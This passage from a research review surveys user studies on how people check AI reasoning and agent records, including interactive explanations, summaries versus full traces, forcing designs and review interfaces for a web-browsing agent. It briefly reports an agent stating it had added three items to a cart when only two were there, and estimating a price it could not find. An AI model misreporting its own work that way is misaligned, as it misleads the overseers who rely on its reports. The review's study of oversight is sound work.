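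The console did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people with it accepted wrong predictions about as often as people who saw only the highlights. The experiment was large enough to detect small differences. Participants with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, and the others took about 7. On the two crime tasks, however, people with the console were more likely to say the AI's help was useful.

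When asked which details had influenced them most, participants who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age on one of the crime tasks, and race and sex on the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that interaction may reinforce people's existing biases, perhaps because it lets them test the details they already consider important.

In a pilot study, 15 people thought aloud while they worked. They tended either to ignore the console or to play with it too much. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues added a demonstration video and a counter that reminded people to use the console.

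A what-if console gives a judge different information than opening a step does. In the museum example, the judge could lower the number of visits from four to three and see the saving fall from $150 to $50. This would show that the answer depends on the number of visits, an assumption that no item in the tree covers. But the console would still use a price of $100 a visit, so the judge would not learn that the younger child enters free. Liu's participants could also find out that the AI would have made a different prediction about an older defendant, but not whether its prediction about the actual defendant was right.

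### Playing back a solution

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Runtao Zhou and colleagues asked 125 students at two US universities to check the reasoning in solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions of four to seven steps, saying whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

Each student used one of four formats. One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. Plain text explains in sentences that the width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, the length is 10 feet and the area is 50 square feet. Stepped text shows the explanation one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back. The program format turns each step into a line of simple code, such as "width = 10 × 6". The graph shows the quantities as boxes, connected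 by lines that stand for calculations.

A language model first divided each solution into labelled facts, steps and calculations. Templates then arranged this material in each of the four formats, so only the presentation of the reasoning differed.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
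| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Readers were significantly better at judging solutions and identifying the faulty step with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. Time did not differ significantly between any two formats, nor did correct verdicts among the interactive formats.

Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups averaged. Part of the improvement could therefore come from interfaces that made students more suspicious without helping them tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A group that rejected 79% of solutions at random would score 73.5%, the same as the plain-text group, and one that rejected 94.5% at random would score 85.6%, the same as the graph group.

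The localisation results are better evidence that the formats helped. Someone who rejects a solution blindly and guesses among its four to seven steps would find the error 14% to 25% of the time. Students using the graph found it 85.2% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than students reading plain text. Greater willingness to reject solutions could have turned some vague doubts into correct answers, but it would not produce that difference alone.

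The study provides very little evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. With about 31 students per format, each false-alarm rate is based on about 31 judgments. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they wanted every student to see all nine types of error, and that a balanced set would have needed 18 solutions, which might have tired students out. They could instead have given each student five correct and five wrong solutions, varying the types of error between students.

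The reported statistics also contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for the overall tests of verdicts, localisation and time. Three such different measures would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. One pairwise comparison for localisation has a test statistic of 300.8, although this statistic can only be a whole number or end in .5. The percentages may still be right, but someone should recalculate the tests from the raw data.

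Even if the improvement is real, it's unclear what caused it. The interactive formats put the problem in a second panel beside the solution, added a short summary of its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. Plain text had none of these features. The summary alone might help a student notice that a solution used the wrong number. Showing one step at a time was probably not essential. Zhou and colleagues say the program format did not do this, yet it scored slightly higher than stepped text. Among students using the graph, 97% rated the playback feature neutral or positive, compared with 82% of those using stepped text and 57% of those using the program.

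The breakdown by type of error doesn't help identify the cause either. The types included miscalculations, missing steps, invented facts and wrong unit conversions. Interactive formats scored higher on most types, but the difference was not significant for any one of them.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about partial inspection is that students had no time limit and could see every step, so they didn't have to decide which parts of the argument to trust without reading them. The buttons only let them control the pace and return to earlier steps. The students had also all taken mathematics beyond high school, so they could have solved the problems themselves, which a judge who needs a reasoning tree usually can't do.

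### Plain text, plans and subproblems

If a clearer structure helps readers find errors, dividing a solution into subproblems, as a reasoning tree does, should help too. Lim and colleagues tested this with 50 people, using solutions that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote in six formats. The formats were the answer alone, plain step-by-step text, several independently generated solutions with the answer chosen by a vote among them, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a reusable template filled in for the problem at hand.

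The questions covered school arithmetic, logic puzzles and combining facts from several passages. Lim and colleagues started with 140 candidates and kept the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions, which averaged only about four steps. Each participant checked all six versions of one question for errors, in random order.

| Format | False alarms on correct solutions | Errors noticed in faulty solutions | Right step, among those who named a step |
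|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 |
| Several solutions | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 |
| Subproblems | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 |
| Template | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that plain step-by-step text best supports checking. It had the lowest false-alarm rate, 7.7% compared with 20.8% for subproblems, and the highest localisation rate, 95.5% compared with 90.5%.

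The comparison with subproblems rests on very few responses. Two readers of plain text raised a false alarm, compared with five readers of subproblems, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time if the formats were equally good. If two more readers of plain text and one fewer reader of subproblems had raised a false alarm, the rates would have been 15% and 17%. For localisation, one reader of plain text and two readers of subproblems named the wrong step. Lim and colleagues also count "I cannot determine" as a false alarm when the solution is correct, so some of the seven readers may only have been unsure.

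The mix of questions also differed between the two formats. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the subproblem and template formats, so every plain-text solution to those questions was correct. Readers may find correct factual answers easier or harder to accept than correct answers to logic puzzles, and either would affect the comparison.

The evidence against plans and templates is stronger. Readers who named a step chose the right one 57% of the time with a plan and 52% with a template. Plans scored 38 points below plain text, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Readers noticed that something was wrong about equally often in all six formats, so plans made errors harder to locate but not harder to notice. Perhaps readers were unsure whether to blame the plan or the step that carried it out.

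These error-detection rates, from 92% to 96%, are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because each reader saw six versions of the same question, some correct and some faulty. Readers could spot a mistake by comparing versions, which is impossible with a single answer.

The readers' opinions did not always match their performance. Thirteen readers chose plans as the most helpful format overall, 11 chose subproblems and 11 chose plain text. Subproblems got the most votes for making it easy to see where reasoning went wrong (13, against 10 for plain text) and beat plain text 16 to 6 for helping people evaluate a solution critically. But 16 readers thought errors were easiest to detect in plain text, and 9 chose subproblems. Readers' preference for structure was therefore weaker than the summary by Lim and colleagues suggests.

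Still, the mismatch over locating errors in plans is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure only opinions. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an interface that presents reasoning as self-contained steps, which users can challenge and correct. In its user study, people found structured reasoning more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought. Self-contained steps might well be easier to check, since isolated steps often fail because their premises are missing. But people who feel able to assess the reasoning do not necessarily catch more errors. Liu's participants also found the console useful when it did not improve their accuracy.

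Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step mattered most for reaching the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, readers' agreement was 0.30 for plain text, 0.19 for subproblems and 0.11 for templates. For the step that introduced an important supporting fact, agreement on subproblems was only 0.05. If people disagree about which of four steps is important, judges with a limited budget will probably open different branches of a large tree, and some will use their openings on branches that hardly affect the answer.

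Readers did better with structured formats in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, while plain text did well in Lim and colleagues', but the two experiments compared different kinds of formats. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and changed its layout, adding colours, a summary and controls. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a new solution for each format, so the length and wording varied along with the structure. Both results could be right if visual aids help readers follow a solution but dividing it into a plan or subproblems does not help in itself. That matters for reasoning trees because their main feature is dividing a solution into parts. Neither experiment used solutions long enough for readers to benefit from skipping most of them.

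### A tree that starts open

Hippo, an interface presented in *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the reasoning trees described here. It uses GPT-4o to divide the long reasoning trace of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, into a tree of topics and subtopics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate any item, and Hippo writes a new answer from the edited reasoning. It also pauses where the model has made an assumption about the user. For example, if the model is planning a holiday and the budget is unclear, Hippo asks the user for it.

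Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with a version that showed the same kind of reasoning as editable plain text. Sixteen people used both versions to think through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to intervene when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with plain text, their ability to make sense of it at 6.44 and 5.19, and their awareness of its assumptions at 6.25 and 4.69. All three differences were statistically significant.

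The study did not measure whether people caught errors. Participants were more confident in their decisions with Hippo (6.06 compared with 5.06), but the dilemmas have no correct answers, so there is no way to tell whether the added confidence was justified. Their caution when reading the final answer did not change significantly. Seven participants became more cautious, seven became less cautious and two stayed the same. One of those who became less cautious said that working through the reasoning made the answer easier to trust. A judge who has inspected part of a tree could similarly come to trust parts that nobody has checked.

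Hippo let users collapse any branch of the reasoning tree into a short summary, but none of the 16 participants did so while the tree was growing. Participants said they wanted to see all the steps as they appeared. Three collapsed a branch after the tree was complete, mainly to look over the reasoning as a whole. One suggested a top-down tree that users could expand instead.

Whether branches start open or closed probably matters. In Hippo, every branch starts open, and the reader has little reason to close one after reading it. In the museum tree, the judge has to decide whether each closed item is worth opening. People who are content to leave everything open may not be good at choosing what to open, and the study doesn't test that.

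The order in which a tree presents its items also matters. Hippo grows its tree depth first, finishing one branch before it starts the next. In the earlier tree of 84 items, the first of the four main branches contains 21 items, so a judge who read depth first and could read only 20 items would never see the second main subquestion. A breadth-first tree shows all four main subquestions at once, so the judge can compare them and choose a branch. Pang and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an overview first and details where the reader wants them.

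Two people asked to use Hippo for their own work after the study, and they behaved differently from most of the 16 participants. A financial analyst considering whether one company should buy another kept the tree manageable by collapsing each branch as it appeared. A neuroscientist with a question about memory felt that the tree had answered it halfway through and wanted to skip to the final answer. Experts with a real question may be more selective than study participants because they already know which branches they need, though two cases are too few to establish this.

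The text version also gave participants control over the reasoning, but only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One said they knew they could edit the text but did not know where to start. Liu's participants had the same trouble with the what-if console. Hippo reduced this problem by pausing to ask specific questions, and every participant answered at least some of them. However, these questions were about the user's own circumstances, which the user knows best. A judge checking facts needs questions about the points where the reasoning may be wrong, and a model that could identify those points might have corrected the errors itself. Asking too many questions can also make users doubt the model, as happened with one participant.

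### Filtering the steps

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, an interface that suggests where to look. It replaces the plain-text reasoning in a chat with an overview of all the steps, draws the links between them and highlights suspected errors. Readers can also filter the steps by importance. One filter applies PageRank, which scores items by their position in a network, to the links between premises and conclusions. The other scores each step by its contribution to the final answer.

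An importance filter would let a judge skip steps that don't affect the answer, and so open fewer steps in a long argument. But the steps that matter most are not always the ones most likely to be wrong. In the museum tree, the whole answer depends on the final subtraction, which is correct. The mistake is in the step about whether both children pay, which a filter might rank lower because it affects the answer only through the price of a visit. The best step to open is one that is both doubtful and important enough to change the answer.

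ReasonDiag also highlights steps where the model expresses uncertainty and links them to the earlier steps they refer to. This could direct a judge to a real weakness, such as a calculation the model reconsidered and never settled, though not to a confident mistake like the one in Q1c.

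## Reasoning shown on request, in full or as a summary

ReasonDiag and the other interfaces described above gave readers all of the reasoning and helped them navigate it. Other experiments have varied how much reasoning people see, or let them decide whether to see it. These are closer to the situation of the museum judge, who starts with closed items. But when people could open something, a single button usually revealed the whole explanation, so they could not choose which parts to inspect.

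### Progressive disclosure

Progressive disclosure means showing a simple version first and giving details to people who ask for them. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, recommended it for AI systems after two studies of a program called the E-meter. People wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience, and the E-meter rated how positive or negative the text was. One version showed only the overall rating on a gauge, while the other also coloured individual words to show how each one affected the rating.

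In the first study, 74 people used both versions. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split evenly, with 37 preferring each version, and trusted both about equally. Thirteen said the colours distracted them. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge did so because they believed it considered their writing as a whole, but both versions used the same model, which looked only at single words.

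In the second study, 12 students thought aloud while using the program. Half saw the colours as they typed, and half saw them only after finishing, by clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The colours often confused the students. The model treated the word "I" as slightly negative, which several students thought was a mistake, although other research has linked frequent use of "I" to low mood. One student could not understand why the gauge leaned towards negative when there were more green words than red, then worked out that a few strong words such as "upset" outweighed many mild ones.

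Springer and Whittaker concluded that people may benefit at first from a simplified display that hides possible errors and helps them form a rough idea of how the system works. Those who want a more accurate picture can then look further.

Hiding errors is a serious drawback for someone whose job is to find them. The E-meter's ratings differed from people's own mood scores by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and the plain gauge hid the misread words that might have made a user suspicious. The closed museum tree has the same weakness. Neither study measured whether people noticed wrong ratings, so this early evidence for progressive disclosure is about what people find comfortable and understandable.

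### Making people ask for advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured overreliance. They suspected that people rarely think through each AI suggestion and instead settle on a general rule about whether to follow the system. They looked for designs that would interrupt this habit.

In the experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements, and gave figures for flavour and carbohydrates. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the next highest, so participants could spot the mistake by noticing that an ingredient was missing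 from the list.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a note when the AI was unsure. Three others, which Buçinca and colleagues call cognitive forcing designs, delayed both. In the on-demand design, participants had to click "See AI's suggestion" to see them. In the second, they had to make their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds.

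When the AI was wrong, participants chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People who did the same questions without AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

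Over all questions, accuracy was nearly the same with the two kinds of design, at 56% and 57% of ingredients correct. The AI was wrong on three of the 12 scored questions in each block, so these averages imply that when it was right, participants found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. The forcing designs seem to have also made people somewhat more likely to reject good advice.

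Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least. The evidence is mainly a correlation, in which participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. A direct comparison of the two kinds of design gives weaker support. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust (3.72 and 3.91) and of whether they would like to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78) did not differ significantly.

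Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to measure participants' Need for Cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, high scorers got both the ingredient and its replacement right 2% of the time with the ordinary designs and 11% with the forcing designs. For low scorers, the figures were 3% and 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the ingredient alone, high scorers from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%. The forcing designs helped both groups reject the AI's mistake, but mainly helped high scorers work out the full answer.

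This is the best-known evidence that people rely less on AI when they have to ask for its help, but it applies only loosely to reasoning trees. The 64% and 48% are averages over several designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the effect of the button alone is uncertain. The button also hid the AI's answer, which a judge of a reasoning tree sees from the start. Participants may have benefited mainly from having to think about the meal before seeing that answer.

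### A button that reveals the reasoning

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 participants each checked six factual claims, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. For each claim, they read a language model's answer and decided whether to accept it. One group saw the model's reasoning together with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and the third saw the answer but had to click a button to see the reasoning.

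All the answers were correct, but the reasoning was sound for only half of the claims. The flawed version for Miami was that the city is in California and lies on the Atlantic, so it isn't on the West Coast. Some of the reasoning also ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

The format had no significant effect on anything Sun and colleagues measured. Participants accepted 89% of answers when the reasoning appeared at once, 95% when it was delayed and 88% when they had to click for it. Trust in the information was 3.92, 3.91 and 4.03, respectively, on a five-point scale.

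These results don't show that the format is unimportant. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, and judging by the spread in their answers, the difference of one percentage point between immediate and on-request reasoning has a margin of error of about ten points. Sun and colleagues also don't report how often people clicked the button, so the on-request group may have seen much the same thing as the immediate group or little more than the answers. The average results could look similar either way.

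The study can't measure overreliance either, because it included no wrong answers. Flawed reasoning reduced acceptance from 94% to 86%, so some people rejected a right answer because of a mistake in its reasoning. That is reasonable for someone who doesn't know the facts, but a judge who knows where Miami is should accept the answer and reject only the reasoning.

The closing sentence made more difference than the flaw did. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended with a statement of confidence, 91% when it ended without one, and 84% when it ended with doubt. A system can express confidence effortlessly, and this could easily discourage a judge with a small budget from opening an item.

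When Sun and colleagues asked what would help, some participants wanted a summary followed by the full version, and some wanted to ask follow-up questions. Citing Springer and Whittaker, Sun and colleagues recommend a summary that people can expand. Their experiment tested only a button that showed or hid everything, so the recommendation comes from participants' preferences.

### Full traces and summaries

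The largest recent experiment on the amount of reasoning shown is *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026). Its 559 participants used an AI chat assistant to solve ten logical reasoning problems like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time.

One group saw only the AI's answer to each problem. Another saw the answer and a short summary of the AI's reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. All participants could ask the AI as many further questions as they liked.

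| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average time for the whole study, in minutes | 43 | 59 | 51 |

People with a summary solved almost the same number of problems as those with the answer alone (d = 0.05, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations), but their trust in the AI was about 0.3 standard deviations higher. People with the full trace trusted the AI about as much as those with a summary but solved fewer problems than both other groups, by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the answer alone and 0.48 compared with the summary.

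Fernandes and colleagues report total scores, without separating the problems the AI got right from those it got wrong, but the totals still give some information about overreliance. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 5, so any points above 5 must have come from problems the AI got wrong. The average participant must therefore have solved at least 24% of those problems when they saw only the AI's answer, 22% with a summary and 9% with a full trace. The true figures are higher if participants sometimes rejected the AI's right answers.

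It isn't clear that the length of the full trace caused the lower scores. The traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the other two groups used GPT-5, which shows users only summaries of its reasoning. Both models scored 5 out of 10 on the chosen problems, but they may have differed in how they wrote or how convincing their mistakes were. The button was another difference, though Fernandes and colleagues expected it to help by giving people time to think before they saw the answer, so they find the poor result more striking. The comparison between the summary and the answer alone has neither problem, because the same model produced both.

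About 35% of participants with full traces and 28% of those with summaries said they mainly took their answers from the AI. About 21% and 29%, respectively, said they formed their own answer first and compared it with the AI's. One in ten of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one person asked the AI to "dumb it down" and summarise it. Fernandes and colleagues see the result as evidence against the cost-benefit account of checking, but that account predicts that explanations help when they make checking easy, and a long trace doesn't make checking easy.

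Many chat products already hide the reasoning behind a drop-down that users can expand. Fernandes and colleagues left this out because it would have added another factor to the design. Their experiment has a full display and a summary display, but no group that could start with a summary and open the rest.

### Traces that help people accept right answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, separated right answers from wrong ones. They gave high school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem, as is true of a judge who needs a reasoning tree.

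Each person in five groups of 25 judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong. Everyone saw the problem and the answer. One group saw nothing else, one also saw the raw reasoning trace, and one also saw a summary of the trace in fewer than 250 words. The other two groups also saw an explanation that a different model had written afterwards. For one group, it argued that the answer was right. For the other, it argued both that the answer might be right and that it might be wrong. Participants earned $0.25 for each correct judgment.

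| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer, compared with 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the one-sided argument. People with the trace accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and more right ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increase false trust.

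The figures for wrong answers range from 46.9% to 58.0%. Each is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, even before accounting for each person making several judgments. No display clearly helped people catch more errors than another. The increase in right answers accepted with the full trace, from 60.4% to 75.0%, is somewhat better supported, but it could still be a chance result among many comparisons.

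Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments for and against an answer. Wrong answers were accepted least often with this display, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The arguments against an answer could also be very general. In one published example, the arguments against a correct answer include a warning that errors in a later part of the calculation "could alter the result". That warning applies to almost any calculation, so a judge with a limited budget learns little from it.

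Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument got the best rating, with 83.0% of responses positive, although another model had written it without seeing how DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem. The actual trace got 56.5%. Evidently, people can't tell whether a clear explanation is faithful.

People seem to have become suspicious of an answer when they found its trace unhelpful. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. The published figures imply that about 56% of answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of answers with helpful ones. Confusing reasoning was at most a weak sign of error, but a judge could treat it as a reason to open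 more items below a step that makes no sense.

### Opening evidence or opening an argument

The content a button reveals matters, as well as who presses it. *To Believe or Not To Believe*, cited earlier as evidence that explanations can encourage people to accept answers, compared three things that a button could reveal. The 162 participants checked details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. Clicking a button beside a detail showed one group the full article, another group the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the last group a language model's explanation of why the detail was correct.

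| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right details rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Seconds for each correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the details, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The first two rows are calculated from the published averages. For example, people with the model's explanation accepted 86.5% of details and judged 80.8% correctly. If 30% of the details were wrong, they must have accepted almost all the correct details and about 60% of the wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* reports that overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the groups, ranging from 80.8% to 85.7%. The main result is that people with the explanation caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups, but overall accuracy doesn't reflect this because they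 also rejected hardly any correct details.

The three paragraphs gave people a small part of the source, chosen by a program that was not designed to get the answer accepted. This made them faster than people with the full article without making them miss more errors, but they rejected more correct details. When checking a detail required combining information from several parts of the article, people with the full text were more accurate than those with the model's explanation. They were also more accurate than those with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

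The explanations may have been especially misleading because the researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The explanations actually came from the same model that had extracted the details, which was prompted to justify them. Even so, it sometimes argued that a wrong detail was wrong. Explanations from a model that tried to find errors might have worked better.

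The buttons resemble display on request, but the experiment provides little evidence about how people use them when opening them is optional. The researchers excluded an article from a person's results if the person never opened its full text, or if they opened the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of its five details. They replaced participants who had two or more articles excluded. These exclusions made sense for comparing what the buttons revealed, but they removed the data that would show how often judges leave items closed.

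*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that evidence is more useful than argument when an AI is wrong. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants were most accurate if it gave sources without an explanation. When the answer was right, they were most accurate if it gave both.

Showing reasoning on request depends on people looking more carefully when they need to, and they sometimes do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether an AI's answer was right. When the display showed the model's uncertainty about its answer as a whole, people checked more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. When it showed uncertainty about relationships within the answer, people checked outside sources less, perhaps because the display already seemed to tell them enough.

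### The studies side by side

No study in the table below limited how much people could read. Values within a cell follow the order of the displays in the second column. "Errors caught" means wrong answers that people did not accept. For Fernandes and colleagues, it is the minimum share that people must have solved correctly. The errors caught and right answers rejected for *To Believe or Not To Believe*, and the right answers rejected for Buçinca and colleagues, are calculated from published averages.

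| Study | What people saw | Who chose when it appeared | Budget | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Whittaker | Mood rating alone; rating with coloured words | The software, except for six users with a button | None | Not measured | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Advice and explanation at once; advice and explanation held back | The participant, in one of the three designs that held them back | None | 36%; 52% | 28%; 33% | 3.9; 3.7 out of 5 |
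| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning at once; after a delay; on request | The participant, in the on-request group | None | No wrong answers | 11%; 5%; 12% | 3.9; 3.9; 4.0 out of 5 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Answer only; summary; full trace | The software, though the full-trace group chose when to see the answer | None | At least 24%; 22%; 9% | Not reported | 3.6; 3.8; 3.8 out of 5 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only; full trace; summary; argument for; arguments for and against | The software | None | 46%; 46%; 49%; 42%; 53% | 40%; 25%; 34%; 26%; 32% | Accepted answers that were wrong: 47%; 42%; 44%; 44%; 41% |
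| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | Full article; three paragraphs; model's explanation | The participant, but the analysis excluded people who rarely looked | None | 74%; 81%; 40% | 9%; 16%; 2% | 4.1; 4.3; 5.4 out of 7 |

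## Choosing what to open in the record of an AI agent

Readers could get through the reasoning in the studies above in a few minutes. An AI agent, which carries out a task on its own by browsing the web, editing files or running programs, can produce a much longer record. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents worked for anything from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. Most of them needed at least an hour to make sense of what the agents returned.

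People read agents' records selectively. Of the 14 researchers who later tested an interface for Suh and colleagues, 13 said they skim an agent's outputs and start with whatever looks important, and only two read from beginning to end. In interviews with 17 developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that the most visible oversight work is review after the agent has finished, and that the developers did little monitoring while it ran. Nobody gave these reviewers an inspection budget, but their time limits how much they can inspect.

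### The layers of a record

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that uses a web browser. One of their tasks is almost the museum example, with the Seattle Aquarium in place of the museum, the same family and the same four visits. Below the final answer, the record of such a task has four layers:

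- The plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, such as finding the price of a day ticket.
- A step summary describes what the agent did during one step. It is all the reviewer sees while the step is collapsed.
- An action is a single click, search or page visit, with a line of text describing it.
- A screenshot shows the web page at that moment. For an agent that writes code, the output of each command plays the same part.

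A reviewer who doubts the $150 could expand the step about ticket prices, find the action in which the agent read the ticket page, and click the icon beside it to jump to the screenshot, which would show the line about children under 4.

An agent's record can be opened layer by layer like a reasoning tree, but it follows the order of events. Opening a step shows the actions taken during it, including dead ends, rather than the subquestions its result depends on, so the reviewer has to work out which step produced a doubtful number. The agent writes the plan, the summaries and the descriptions of its actions, while software captures the screenshots and command outputs at the bottom layer. Only that layer is independent of the system under review.

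### Three ways of summarising the same record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants used an unmodified Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Participants and the agent together failed in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to answer the aquarium question.

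The one failed pizza order included garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote that it had added three items, but the cart held only two, and the participant believed the agent. In six runs of the aquarium question, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. One saw that the agent had not used the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Several participants opened the record only when the final answer looked unlikely, so they had no reason to check a wrong price that looked plausible.

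The next study compared three hand-made summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in prose, with underlined phrases. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. Clicking on part of any summary opened the relevant screenshots, and the full record was always available. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

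| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 |

The difference between the flowchart and the specification is only suggestive, since a gap that large would arise about 14% of the time even if the two were equally good. Each summary also came with its own set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have contained easier errors. Participants with the specification also took longer and went back to the full record more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), so some of its advantage may come from extra reading.

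Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer at some point because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this mistake, because an agent can take sensible steps in a sensible order and still misread a page. Others accepted an answer because evidence was attached to it, or did not open all the screenshots behind a claim. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. The list lets reviewers inspect assumptions that a record of actions leaves out, such as whether the family qualifies for residents' prices. In the earlier aquarium task, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family did not qualify.

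For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record, so that clicking a requirement scrolled to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of Magentic-UI. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, so this is one of the few experiments here with something close to a fixed budget. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

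| | Magentic-UI copy | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Seconds taken when catching an error | 271 | 230 |
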